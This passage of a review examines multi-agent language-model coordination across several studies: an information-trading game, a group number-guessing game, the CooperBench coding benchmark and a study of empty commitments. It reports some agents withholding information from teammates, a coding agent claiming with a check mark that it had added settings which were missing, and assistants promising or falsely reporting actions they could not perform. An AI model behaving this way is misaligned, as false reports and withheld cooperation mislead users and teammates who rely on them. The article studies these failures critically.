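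The notes have other weaknesses as evidence. The researchers searched them for set phrases, which can also appear in notes that argue against withholding. The agent had to list its actions before writing the note, so it may have been justifying a choice it had already written down. The o3-mini notes come from separate runs that averaged 27.2 tasks, compared with 102.8 in the main experiment.

Besides withholding information, o3's agents often failed to submit tasks they were able to complete. They submitted only 44.6 percent of the tasks for which they held all four pieces, and submitting the rest would have raised their total from 34 to about 77. When the software handled deliveries, they submitted every such task, so they knew how to submit. Something about the ordinary game, perhaps the bargaining, kept them from doing it.

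*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* states in its plain-language summary that many of the models refused to help. But of the eight models, only o3 both made few deliveries and often talked about withholding information. GPT-5-mini shows the same pattern more weakly, and o3-mini probably doesn't show it.

### From ten agents to twenty

A shortage of work does not lower output per agent in the larger team, because each added agent brings two open tasks and gets a new one whenever it submits one. The ceiling rises from 204 tasks with ten agents to 400.2 with twenty. But the number of pieces stays at 100, so if the agents split them evenly, each starts with five instead of ten.

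The next table gives the full comparison, with results for ten agents before each arrow and for twenty after it. Pipeline efficiency is the share of tasks an agent submits out of those for which it holds all four pieces. It is meant to measure whether agents finish work once they can, regardless of how well their teammates help.

| Model | Tasks completed | Share of ceiling (%) | Messages per task | Requests answered (%) | Pipeline efficiency as reported (%) |
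|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 → 292.6 | 79 → 73 | 3.1 → 4.3 | 108.1 → 91.9 | 99.8 → 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 → 203.6 | 65 → 51 | 3.5 → 5.9 | 87.7 → 74.5 | 89.7 → 50.9 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 → 187.0 | 50 → 47 | 4.4 → 5.9 | 94.6 → 80.4 | 95.4 → 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.4 → 81.6 | 41 → 20 | 10.3 → 9.4 | 52.0 → 44.2 | 89.6 → 20.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.2 → 121.4 | 37 → 30 | 10.6 → 14.3 | 45.4 → 38.6 | 95.1 → 30.3 |
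| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 → 108.4 | 30 → 27 | 5.0 → 6.7 | 65.9 → 56.0 | 67.9 → 27.1 |
| o3 | 34.4 → 73.4 | 17 → 18 | 29.0 → 35.2 | 60.1 → 51.1 | 44.6 → 18.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 → 27.0 | 6 → 7 | 24.0 → 20.7 | 77.0 → 65.5 | 11.0 → 6.8 |
| Program (ceiling) | 204.0 → 400.2 | 100 → 100 | 7.7 → 11.5 | 100.0 → 85.0 | 100.0 → 100.0 |

(Values above 100 percent for requests answered mean that agents also sent pieces nobody had asked for. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini, the ten-agent totals here are somewhat lower than the 93.5 and 78.7 tasks that Yadav and colleagues report for the same setting elsewhere.)

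Take o3-mini. Multiplying tasks by messages per task gives the approximate number of messages in a run:

$$102.8 \times 4.4 \approx 452, \qquad 187.0 \times 5.9 \approx 1{,}103.$$

When the team grows from ten to twenty agents, total messages increase about 2.4-fold and completed tasks about 1.8-fold. The average agent sends about a fifth more messages per round (2.8, up from 2.3) and completes 9 percent fewer tasks (9.4, down from 10.3).

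The drop in o3-mini's output per agent could be due to chance. The 95 percent interval around its ten-agent result runs from about 86 to 120 tasks. Doubling that interval gives 171 to 240, which includes the 187.0 tasks the twenty-agent team completed. The results are firmer for two other models. With Claude Sonnet 4, messages grew 2.6-fold but output only 1.5-fold, and with Gemini-2.5-Pro, messages grew 2.5-fold and output 1.8-fold. DeepSeek-R1 completed no more tasks with twenty agents than with ten, but it also sent fewer messages. For o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, output slightly more than doubled from a very low level. The other six models used less of their potential in the larger team, and five of them also needed more messages per task.

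Some of the extra messages are unavoidable. If every agent starts with the same number of pieces, the four pieces for a task are spread across an average of 3.1 other agents in a team of ten and 3.6 in a team of twenty. An agent that writes once to each holder would therefore send about 14 percent more messages in the larger team. Messages per task actually rose by 34 percent for o3-mini, 39 percent for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 69 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.

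The program's messages per task also rose by 49 percent, although it reached its full potential output. It probably sends more messages because it asks everyone who has a copy, and a larger team holds more copies of each piece. Agents that ask several holders in case one doesn't answer would show a similar increase. A rise in messages per task is therefore weak evidence of poor coordination unless output also falls short, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.

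When Yadav and colleagues extended the game for ten agents from 20 rounds to 30, messages per task fell from 3.1 to 2.4 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 29.0 to 19.1 for o3. Agents accumulate pieces as they play, so later tasks require fewer requests. The team of twenty therefore didn't send more messages merely because it did more work in total.

Most of the apparent collapse in pipeline efficiency that Yadav and colleagues describe from the last two columns of the table comes from a change of measure. For o3-mini, the reported fall is from 95.4 percent with ten agents to 46.8 percent with twenty. But for all eight models, the twenty-agent figure equals the number of completed tasks divided by 400, to within rounding. For o3-mini, 187.0 divided by 400 is 46.8 percent. That is a share of the ceiling, not the share of ready tasks that agents submitted. In their separate comparison of game lengths,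 Yadav and colleagues give the ten-agent o3-mini team an efficiency of 51.4 percent, which is 102.8 divided by 200. By the same measure, the larger teams lost some efficiency, with o3-mini falling from 51.4 to 46.8 percent and Gemini-2.5-Pro from 80.5 to 73.2.

The figures for requests answered are suspect for a different reason, because each twenty-agent figure is 85 percent of the ten-agent figure, to within rounding, for all eight models and for the program, which answers every request by design. Eight models that behave so differently would be unlikely to decline by the same proportion. The twenty-agent figures look like the ten-agent figures multiplied by a constant, so they are not evidence that agents in larger teams ignore more requests.

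With twenty agents, most models still produce moderately less per agent, and teams send more messages per task. Yadav and colleagues attribute the loss to harder planning, since each agent has more possible partners and actions to consider. The directory and the list of revenues also grow with the team, and every agent reads both on every turn. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't repeat the automation experiment with twenty agents, so it's unclear whether the larger teams lose output in asking, delivering or submitting. Results from two team sizes also can't show whether the loss grows steadily or starts at some point between ten and twenty agents.

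### Explicit rules and small rewards

The ordinary instructions tell agents to cooperate but not how. One remedy added a protocol of three rules: request all the information you need, send information to agents who requested it, and submit tasks as soon as you can. Another paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece of information it shared. The software ignored duplicate deliveries, so agents couldn't be paid twice for the same piece. Yadav and colleagues also tried hiding the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and each agent's own earlier notes.

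The table gives the number of tasks completed by teams of ten.

| Model | Ordinary game | Protocol | Reward | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
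| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |

The reward nearly tripled o3's output. This is probably the best evidence that o3's agents had been holding back, because a small payment would do little for agents that were unable to deliver. It does not show why they held back, because agents can also infer from a payment for sharing that sharing is the goal of the game, and the protocol raised o3's output by 83 percent without paying them.

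The protocol doubled GPT-5-mini's output and raised DeepSeek-R1's by 78 percent, and both teams sent far fewer messages. GPT-5-mini went from 10.6 messages per task to 3.3, so its total number of messages fell by more than a third even with twice the output. Many of the earlier messages, such as repeated requests and offers to trade, evidently resulted from the failure to coordinate and were not required by the work.

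Yadav and colleagues argue that protocols help models that lack competence and rewards help models that fail to cooperate. That holds for o3 but only loosely for the others. Judging by the automation experiment, GPT-5-mini is one of the models that fail to cooperate, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the reward. Gemini-2.5-Flash is the clearest case of a model that asks poorly, but it completed only 13 more tasks under the protocol, whose first rule is to ask for everything. The protocol also targets cooperation, since its second rule is to share.

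Hiding information gave o3-mini its largest gain. Seeing other agents' revenues might have made its agents competitive, but the gain fits the overload explanation equally well, because the change also removed their old notes and shortened what they had to read. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 15 percent fewer tasks when this information was hidden, though its results varied widely between runs.

The remedies also show that counting answered requests can understate an improvement. Under the protocol, DeepSeek-R1's agents completed 78 percent more tasks, but the share of requests they answered rose only from 52.0 to 56.9 percent. An agent that asks three holders for the same piece needs only one of them to send it, so the two unanswered requests do no harm.

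Both remedies are easy to apply because they change only the prompt and the game's payments, whereas training for team reward changes the model. Yadav and colleagues tested them only with ten agents, so their effect on larger teams is unknown.

### Newer models and more realistic work

Yadav and colleagues argue that their game probably understates the problem, because real teams also face competing incentives and limits on communication. Real agents often don't know who has the information they need, whereas agents in this game have a complete directory. But the game may also prompt behaviour that ordinary work would not. Unlike an agent sharing a file with a colleague's agent, agents in the game see a list of everyone's revenue in dollars and are told that agents can falsify information. A model could easily respond as if this were a competitive trading game, despite the instruction to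 cooperate.

Newer models have replaced all eight in the study, and some of them are considerably better at getting information from teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in teams of two to five. In one set of tests, a teammate has the decisive fact but doesn't realise it matters, and the model has to keep asking until the team has everything it needs. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88 percent of these tests, compared with 30 percent for models with downloadable weights. The scores count only problems that each model could solve alone when given all the facts, so the gap is unlikely to reflect problem-solving ability.

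These tests mostly measure asking, which o3 already did well when software handled the deliveries. Another set comes closer to measuring willingness to help, with tests in which a teammate struggles or a necessary job has no owner, and nobody asks the model to step in. The leading models passed 73 percent of these tests, and the downloadable models passed 16 percent.

Wu and colleagues also found that general capability predicts much of a model's overall score as a teammate, unlike in the game with ten agents. The reversal between o3 and o3-mini may therefore be peculiar to those two models rather than a general drawback of capability. Wu and colleagues did not rerun the game with ten and twenty agents, so the loss of output in the larger teams has still been shown only for models from 2025.

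## Overreaction in a number-guessing game for groups

Agents that trade information can fail because they ask for it badly, withhold it or lose track of their messages. Group Binary Search is a simpler game that rules out these failures, because the players share one goal, have nothing to give each other and cannot send messages. Each player only has to decide how strongly to react to feedback on the group's result.

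### How the game works

Roberts and Goldstone (2011), in *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, designed the game for people. A computer picks a hidden target between 51 and 100. In each round, every player submits a whole number from 0 to 50 without seeing the others' numbers. The computer adds up the numbers and gives everyone the same feedback, which is either directional ("too high" or "too low") or numerical, which also gives the size of the error. The game ends when the sum equals the target or after 15 rounds.

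A single player with directional feedback could halve the range of possible targets each round and would need fewer than five rounds on average. In a group, the sum also depends on what the other players submit in the same round. Suppose three players submit 20 each and learn that the sum is too low by 15. If each adds 5, the group hits the target of 75. If each adds 15, the sum rises to 105, which is too high by 30.

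Roberts and Goldstone ran the game with 106 students in 18 groups of 2 to 17. Each group played ten games, alternating between the two kinds of feedback.

### Humans and LLM agents compared

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) repeated the 18 sessions with LLM agents, using the same group sizes and targets. It tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, usually with one model per group. Each agent saw its own guesses and the feedback from every earlier round of the session. One prompt asked for a number straight away, and another asked the agent to reason step by step first.

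The table gives the average number of rounds with the step-by-step prompt. The first number in each cell is for numerical feedback and the second for directional feedback. An unsolved game counts as 15 rounds.

| Players | 2–3 per group | 4–7 per group | 10–17 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 / 9.3 | 8.7 / 10.8 | 11.1 / 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 / 6.7 | 8.1 / 7.6 | 12.9 / 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 / 6.7 | 8.4 / 10.5 | 12.0 / 12.6 |
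| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 / 8.1 | 13.7 / 11.6 | 15.0 / 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 / 7.2 | 14.6 / 10.0 | 14.8 / 14.1 |

Larger groups took longer, both for humans and for LLM agents. DeepSeek-V3 beat the humans in medium-sized groups, by a wide margin with directional feedback. The humans' lead is clearest in large groups with numerical feedback, where they solved half their games, compared with 45 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1, 30 percent for DeepSeek-V3, 5 percent for Llama and none for Gemini.

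The table's human figures for directional feedback call for some caution, because Roberts and Goldstone reported fewer rounds for the same 18 groups (6.8, 9.8 and 12.0). The two papers' figures for numerical feedback are nearly the same. By Roberts and Goldstone's directional figures, the two DeepSeek models only tied with people in the smallest groups, and the other two models did worse.

Numerical feedback includes everything in directional feedback, so it should never hurt a player that uses it well. It saved the humans between two and five rounds per game. Among the LLM agents in the table, only those running on DeepSeek-V3.1 gained from it at every group size. Medium-sized groups of Llama agents solved 76 percent of their games when they knew only the direction of the error but 4 percent when they also knew its size, so the extra number evidently led them to play worse.

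### Why the same correction overshoots in a larger group

An illustrative model shows how a correction that suits a pair can be far too strong for ten players. Let $e_t$ be the group's error in round $t$, meaning the sum minus the target. Suppose every player corrects by the same fraction $g$ of that error. With $n$ players, the next error is

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - n\,g\,e_t = (1-ng)\,e_t.$$

The error shrinks only if $1-ng$ lies between −1 and 1, so the group settles only when

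$$0 < ng < 2.$$

When $ng$ is below 1, the group approaches the target from one side. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but by less each time. Above 2, every overshoot is larger than the one before.

If $g = 0.5$, each player corrects half the error. In a pair, $ng$ is 1 and the group hits the target in the next round. In a group of ten, $ng$ is 5 and each error is four times as large as the last, in the opposite direction. If the target is 80 and ten players submit 9 each, the sum is 10 too high. Each player subtracts 5, which makes the sum 40 too low. Each then adds 20, which makes it 160 too high. The next correction would take every number below zero, so all ten submit 0, and from then on the sum alternates between 0 and 400 until time runs out. Ten players would settle only with a $g$ below 0.2, and 0.1 would be ideal.

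Maini and colleagues measured the reaction of whole groups to numerical feedback. They plotted the change in the group's sum against the error and fitted a line, whose slope corresponds to $-ng$ in the model. A slope of −1 is a perfect correction. The LLM groups averaged −1.386 and the human groups −0.767, so on average the LLM groups overreacted and the humans underreacted. (The human average hides a slight overreaction in medium-sized groups, at −1.050.)

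In the model, a slope of −1.386 makes each error −0.386 times the last. An error of 40 would become roughly −15, then 6, then −2, then 1. A group that behaved this way would finish long before round 15, so the average overreaction can't explain every failure. The slopes for each LLM, again with the step-by-step prompt, explain more.

| Players | 2–3 per group | 4–7 per group | 10–17 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
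| Humans | −0.59 | −1.05 | −0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.99 | −1.27 | −1.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.02 | −1.21 | −1.46 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.53 | −1.92 | −1.80 |
| Llama 3.3 | −1.86 | −1.87 | −1.63 |

In small groups, the DeepSeek agents corrected almost perfectly. One DeepSeek-V3.1 agent recalled that when a pair was too low by 34, it had raised its number from 25 to 42, a change of 17, or exactly half the error. At the other extreme, Gemini's medium-sized groups had a slope of −1.92, at which an error of 40 would still be about 12 after fourteen corrections. These groups solved only 12 percent of their games with numerical feedback.

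None of the slopes goes past −2, beyond which the model predicts growing swings. But the limits on the numbers a player can submit make it hard for a slope to go much further. The ten players in the example end up alternating between 80 too low, where they add 400, and 320 too high, where they subtract 400. A line through those two points has a slope of exactly −2, although $ng$ is 5. Any group that alternates between two sums gives the same slope, however strongly its members react. A measured slope of −1.9 could therefore come from players who react strongly enough to put $ng$ well above 2.

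The errors at the end of failed games help separate these cases. In large groups with numerical feedback and the step-by-step prompt, Gemini's unsolved games ended an average of 147 away from the target and Llama's 129, both larger than the targets themselves. DeepSeek's two models ended only 7 and 10 away. The Gemini and Llama agents probably failed in the way the model describes. DeepSeek's agents had scaled down their reactions to suit the larger group, but still couldn't reach the target.

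### Covering the last few points

A group can fail without overreacting. Large groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents without step-by-step reasoning reacted less strongly than humans did (a slope of −0.517 versus −0.663), yet they solved only 5 percent of their games with numerical feedback. Their failed games ended about 9 away from the target on average.

Players can submit only whole numbers. If ten players' total is 3 too high, three of them should subtract 1 and the other seven should change nothing. If all ten subtract 1, the total will be 7 too low. Identical agents with identical feedback have no way to choose which three should change. Maini and colleagues found that copies of one model often behaved alike and sometimes submitted the same number.

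Randomising can solve this problem. If each of the ten players subtracts 1 with a probability of 30 percent, exactly three do so about 27 percent of the time, and the group can try again after a miss. According to *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026), identical agents that act independently in certain games provably can't reach the best result without some randomness. Roberts and Goldstone describe a good strategy of this kind for numerical feedback, in which everyone takes an equal share of the error and randomises over the remainder. Players didn't use it, and even when the error divided evenly, nobody in the large groups took exactly an equal share.

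With numerical feedback, 4 percent of human players in small groups kept the same number for a whole game, as did 12 percent in medium-sized groups and 19 percent in large ones. No LLM agent did this. The LLM agents often changed their number in nearly every round and kept changing it when the group was close to the target, while people in larger groups changed theirs less and less.

In the illustrative model, if $m$ of the ten players react and the rest hold, each round multiplies the error by $1-mg$. With $g = 0.5$, ten active players overshoot by more each round, three would settle on the target, and two would reach it in one round. The 19 percent of players who held their number all game would still leave about 14 active players in a group of 17, so the people who stopped near the target probably mattered more. In interviews, many members of large groups said they had stopped reacting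 near the target because they assumed someone else would adjust. At least one person in each large group moved against the feedback, expecting the others to overreact. Roberts and Goldstone found that this compensation slowed the groups down.

Keeping the same number helps only if another agent changes its number. Maini and colleagues tested this by training the model Qwen2.5-14B, rewarding it when it kept its previous number for a coherent reason. The untrained model almost never kept its number, and the final version almost always did. Intermediate versions often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than either extreme. Because the researchers changed the switching rate of a single model, this result is better evidence than the comparison with humans that constant switching causes some of the failures. However, the training may also have changed other things, including how the model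 reasons about the group.

Advice in the prompt was less successful. Maini and colleagues told agents to find a consistent and distinctive role, and to react less if the others seemed to react too much. Agents given this advice took more rounds in five of six combinations of model and feedback. But the new prompt also revealed the group's sum, and the researchers tried it only in groups of two and three, where distinct roles are least useful. Mixing models within a group made the agents less alike but no better at the game. With numerical feedback, mixed groups of four or more solved none of their games. Agents need to differ in ways that complement each other, and a random mixture of habits doesn't ensure that.

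Human groups also improved over five games with directional feedback, needing about 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game, while none of the LLM groups clearly improved. A habit of leaving the last correction to someone else could easily develop over several games, so the lack of learning may be one reason no LLM agent settled into such a role.

### Personas and thinking about the others

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used the same game with directional feedback and did not tell the agents how many they were. In 7,150 runs with GPT-4.1 and groups of 3 to 15, each additional member reduced the odds of success by about 8 percent. At that rate, if a group of three has an 80 percent chance of success, a group of fifteen has a chance of about 60 percent. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, increased the odds. This fits the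 idea that some randomness keeps identical agents from moving together, although Maini and colleagues saw little effect of temperature in small groups.

Riedl then compared three prompts in groups of ten:

- The plain prompt described the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who is fond of classical music.
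- The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

With GPT-4.1 and 200 groups per prompt, the success rates did not differ significantly. The table shows the percentage of groups that succeeded with four other models.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 14 | 5.5 |
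| Llama 3.1 70B | 53 | 59 | 61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60 | 75 | 71 |
| Qwen3 | 51 | 71 | 58 |

Each cell has about 100 groups, so differences of less than roughly 13 points could easily be chance. The gains from personas for Gemini and Qwen3 are larger than that. Adding the instruction to think about the others didn't clearly help any model more than personas alone, and Qwen3's rate fell by 13 points.

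The prompts did change how the agents behaved. With Llama 70B, Riedl found lasting differences between members in 68 percent of groups under the plain prompt, 77 percent with personas and 86 percent with the added instruction. Under this third prompt, GPT-4.1's guesses also predicted the group's next error better, which Riedl takes as a sign of a more stable and integrated group. Groups with more distinct members and steadier behaviour evidently don't always produce guesses that add up to the target.

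Part of the difficulty comes from the prompts, all three of which tell every agent to start with binary search. Riedl also ran the game with a simple program that always guesses the midpoint. Groups of identical copies of the program kept swinging between too high and too low, and solved the game only when the target was divisible by the number of players. The agents therefore had to depart from the recommended strategy to succeed, so their success rates are a poor measure of what they could do with neutral instructions.

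Predicting what other agents will do can also fail because every agent does it in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, had pairs of agents choose between two options for 15 rounds, with 5 points each whenever their choices differed. The agents started on the same option. When neither agent considered its partner and each saw only the partner's last choice, the pair scored nothing. When both predicted the partner's next move, each expected the other to switch, so neither did, and the pair again scored nothing. When only one agent made predictions, the pair scored the full 75 points. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a related problem with identical agents, in which an agent that can't decide between equally good options remains undecided after trying to predict its copy's choice.

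These tests have a clear answer because one agent can adapt to the other. With ten agents, each has to predict what nine others will do, and those nine may be making predictions too. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that copies of one model often coordinated well without communication in two-player games, especially when they had to match each other's choice, but did so far less reliably in larger teams.

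Qwen3 also had a problem that Riedl calls "paralysis under coordination ambiguity". An agent might be told that 8 was too low and 9 too high. No whole number lies between them, so the agent would reread the instructions and start again without submitting a guess. In other cases it reasoned that the others' numbers might have changed, but it had no way to check and kept deliberating. Riedl largely fixed this by adding a line to the prompt that told the agent to repeat its last guess if it found itself reconsidering more than once. That line also makes an agent keep its number when the feedback is confusing, as many people do in large groups. Qwen3's success rates may therefore be partly due to this line as well as to the personas.

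### What the game implies for teams that talk

A single message could remove most of the difficulty. If one player wrote "keep your numbers, I'll make the correction" and the others complied, a group with numerical feedback could often finish in the next round. None of these experiments let players send messages, so the groups' failures don't show that teams with a message channel would fail in the same way.

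However, a channel helps only if the agents use it to settle who acts. Suppose ten coding agents learn at the same time that a shared test is failing. If they all rewrite the code, they will probably break each other's changes, and if each expects a teammate to handle it, the test keeps failing. They could also all write "I'll fix it" at the same moment, which would still leave unsettled who should act. This example is an analogy to the overshoot and deadlock in the game, and measuring how often either happens would require an experiment with messages.

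*Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests a version of the guessing game in which some agents could see what certain teammates had done in earlier rounds. Ten agents running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B played 20 rounds, still without messages. The group's total distance from the target, weighted toward early rounds, was 34 percent smaller when everyone could see everyone than when nobody could see anyone. This suggests that agents with a common goal can benefit from knowing more about each other.

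The same information had the opposite effect when the agents had conflicting private interests. In a game with a group pool much like DayTrader's, full visibility reduced the group's earnings by 41 percent because the agents copied each other's low contributions. In a game about visiting a bar that is pleasant only when it isn't crowded, earnings fell by 35 percent. The teams in Group Binary Search have no private interests, so the game can't be used to study how overreaction combines with agents' own objectives. Its results also come from older models, and we don't know whether current ones react more sensibly in large groups.

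An agent with its own task might be less likely to overreact. In the guessing game, agents must give a number in every round and face no penalty for changing it, so they have little else to do but react. When agents on a team have their own tasks, reacting uses up a step that an agent needs for its own work. This gives it a reason to leave some corrections to others, although teammates' messages can also interrupt that work.

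## Promises that coding agents and assistants do not keep

In the guessing game, a message such as "I'll make the correction" would help only if the sender then made the correction. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pairs of coding agents write better code when they can talk, and its logs contain similar promises that the agents did not keep.

### Two agents, two features, one codebase

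CooperBench has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents start from the same code. Each has to add a different feature and sees only that feature's description. The researchers wrote a joint solution for every set of features, so the two features can always coexist. But in 77 percent of the tasks the two features' reference solutions conflict, so agents that ignore their partner will often make conflicting changes.

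Each agent works on its own copy of the code and cannot see its partner's edits. It can take up to 100 actions, including editing files, running commands and sending its partner free-form text. A message appears in the partner's prompt at the partner's next step. In their instructions, both agents are warned that their copies will be merged, and are asked to announce the exact lines they plan to edit and to finish with a status message.

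Afterwards, software merges the two sets of changes. If the ordinary merge doesn't produce working code, the software tries keeping both agents' lines, and then tries using a small language model to resolve trivial conflicts. The merged code has to pass the tests for both features, or both agents fail. The baseline is a single agent that builds both features.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents with messages | Two agents without messages |
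|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 15% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 15% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 6% | 5% | 3% |

Across the five models, the success rate falls from 32 percent for one agent to 17 percent for two agents that can message each other. This is a relative drop of 46 percent, larger than the 30 percent reported in the paper's abstract.

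Splitting the work can't explain most of the gap between pairs of agents and single agents, though part of it could come from the merge, which a single agent never faces. In a later version of the paper, Khatua and colleagues compared the agents with pairs of human developers under the same constraints, and the human pairs solved nine out of ten tasks while the agent pairs solved three. Weak coding can't explain most of the gap either, because agent pairs running on the best models still failed about half the time on tasks where each agent could build its own feature alone.

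The January version also includes a small test with more agents, on 46 tasks from three sets of features. Success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each added agent brings another feature that has to work, some of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose each agent's part comes out right independently of the others. A success rate of 68.6 percent for pairs then means about 83 percent per agent, which predicts

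$$0.83^3 \approx 0.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.83^4 \approx 0.47$$

for three and four agents. The measured rates are well below that, so the agents probably did get in each other's way more as the team grew. The evidence is thin, though. The tasks were much easier than the benchmark as a whole, and Khatua and colleagues report neither a single-agent result for them nor how many messages each team sent.

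### What the messages buy

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, divided about equally among plans, questions and updates. As the table shows, the messages didn't raise the success rate. A shortage of steps is probably not the reason, because Khatua and colleagues saw no improvement when they raised the limit above 100 actions.

Messages reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models. With an ordinary merge alone, GPT-5's pairs would have succeeded in 20 percent of tasks with messages and 14 percent without. The more forgiving merge steps removed this difference, since keeping both agents' lines resolves many of the conflicts that messages prevent. In a project where every conflict stops the work until someone fixes it, messages would have raised GPT-5's success rate by about six percentage points. MiniMax-M2 and Qwen3-Coder did no better with messages even under the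 ordinary merge.

When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, 29 percent of runs ended in a conflict, compared with 52 percent of other runs. Runs without conflicts also had more plans per question and more mentions of specific line numbers. Khatua and colleagues conclude that questions are a symptom of trouble, which is plausible. But they did not control which agents planned early, so early plans may partly reflect an easier task or a run that was already going well.

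Agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to add options to the same function, which groups items by an attribute. One option controlled whether upper and lower case count as different, and it should have been off by default. The agents exchanged over 3,000 words in ten messages, almost all about line numbers. The second agent then announced a version with the option on by default. The first agent never corrected it, and the task failed because of that one value.

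### Expectation, commitment and communication

Khatua and colleagues classified the failures in two stages. First they defined ten visible symptoms, such as duplicated work or an unanswered question, and had GPT-5 label every failed run. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 runs. Then the researchers read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a cause:

- **Expectation (42 percent).** One agent clearly said what it was doing, but its partner worked as if that code would not exist.
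- **Commitment (32 percent).** An agent did not do what it had promised, or the two never set up an agreement that either could check.
- **Communication (26 percent).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed, for example because one never answered a direct question.

With only 50 runs, the true share of commitment failures could easily be anywhere from 21 to 46 percent. Khatua and colleagues also don't report having a second reader check the causes, which take more judgment to identify than the symptoms. The 32 percent figure is a share of failed runs, and nobody counted how many promises the agents made and kept, so it doesn't measure how reliable an agent's promise is.

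In one logged promise, Agent A said it would add two required settings, `fallback_processor` and `max_batch_size`, to a constructor, the code that sets up a new object. It also promised to add their documentation and the code that initialises them. Later it reported, with a check mark, that line 26 now contained both settings. Its partner couldn't see that line and didn't question the report. The merged constructor had only `fallback_processor`, so the tests that used `max_batch_size` crashed and both agents failed the task.

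Khatua and colleagues present this as a broken commitment, but the published lines of the log don't show whether A never wrote the second setting or the merge removed it. In another run, a merge did erase one agent's additions, with no reported conflict, because the other agent had rewritten the surrounding code.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) uses a second exchange as its main illustration. Agent A warned B not to add A's code to B's copy, because this would cause a conflict. B replied that it would add the complete section, including A's part, and did so. The merged code kept B's faulty version of A's work. B did what it had announced but failed to take account of A's plan, so the case belongs under expectation, though it is easy to mistake for a broken promise.

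In the earlier example, agent B promised agent A a test account. B may fail to create it because it has no permission to create accounts, because it forgets the promise while working on its own task, or because a third agent tells it not to bother. B may also report that the account is ready without having created it. A ends up without a working login in all four cases, but a reminder would help only if B forgot.

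### Promises an agent could never keep

An assistant that runs only when the user writes to it cannot keep a promise to send a reminder tomorrow. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen et al., 2026) defines an empty commitment as a promise that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up, so a checker can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

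Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests for later action, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They gave these to four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, in five setups with different tools. A reply failed if it made an empty promise, falsely reported the action as done, or promised something feasible without calling the tool needed to do it.

| What the agent has | Replies that failed |
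|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools (clock, calculator, document search) | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| Basic tools and tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

The first figure depends heavily on the mix of requests. Without tools, the models failed on 52 percent of the requests the researchers wrote from templates, 26 percent of those adapted from real voice commands, and 12 percent of those from customer support. These three figures also include a version in which the agent plays a support agent. The automatic checker also raises some false alarms. Correcting for these, but not for the failures it missed, gives a rate of at least 31.5 percent.

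The much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 percent of its replies without tools. It usually said that it couldn't do what the user asked. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own, but lenient judging is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Telling the small models in plain sentences when they run and what they remember cut their failure rate without tools from 45.9 to 25.0 percent. It made no difference when they had a scheduler, even though they could have used it to keep their promises. With the scheduler, they failed to make the tool call for about 8 percent of the promises that needed one, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details. A stricter prompt, which told them to schedule the action or say no, reduced failures with a scheduler by 4 percentage points but increased refusals of requests they could have served by 9 points.

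The experiment has one user and one assistant, but agents on a team can also ask each other for impossible things. In one CooperBench run, agent A asked B to insert code directly after a marker in A's copy, which B could not access. If B had agreed, it could not have kept its promise. B built its feature another way, and the tests failed.

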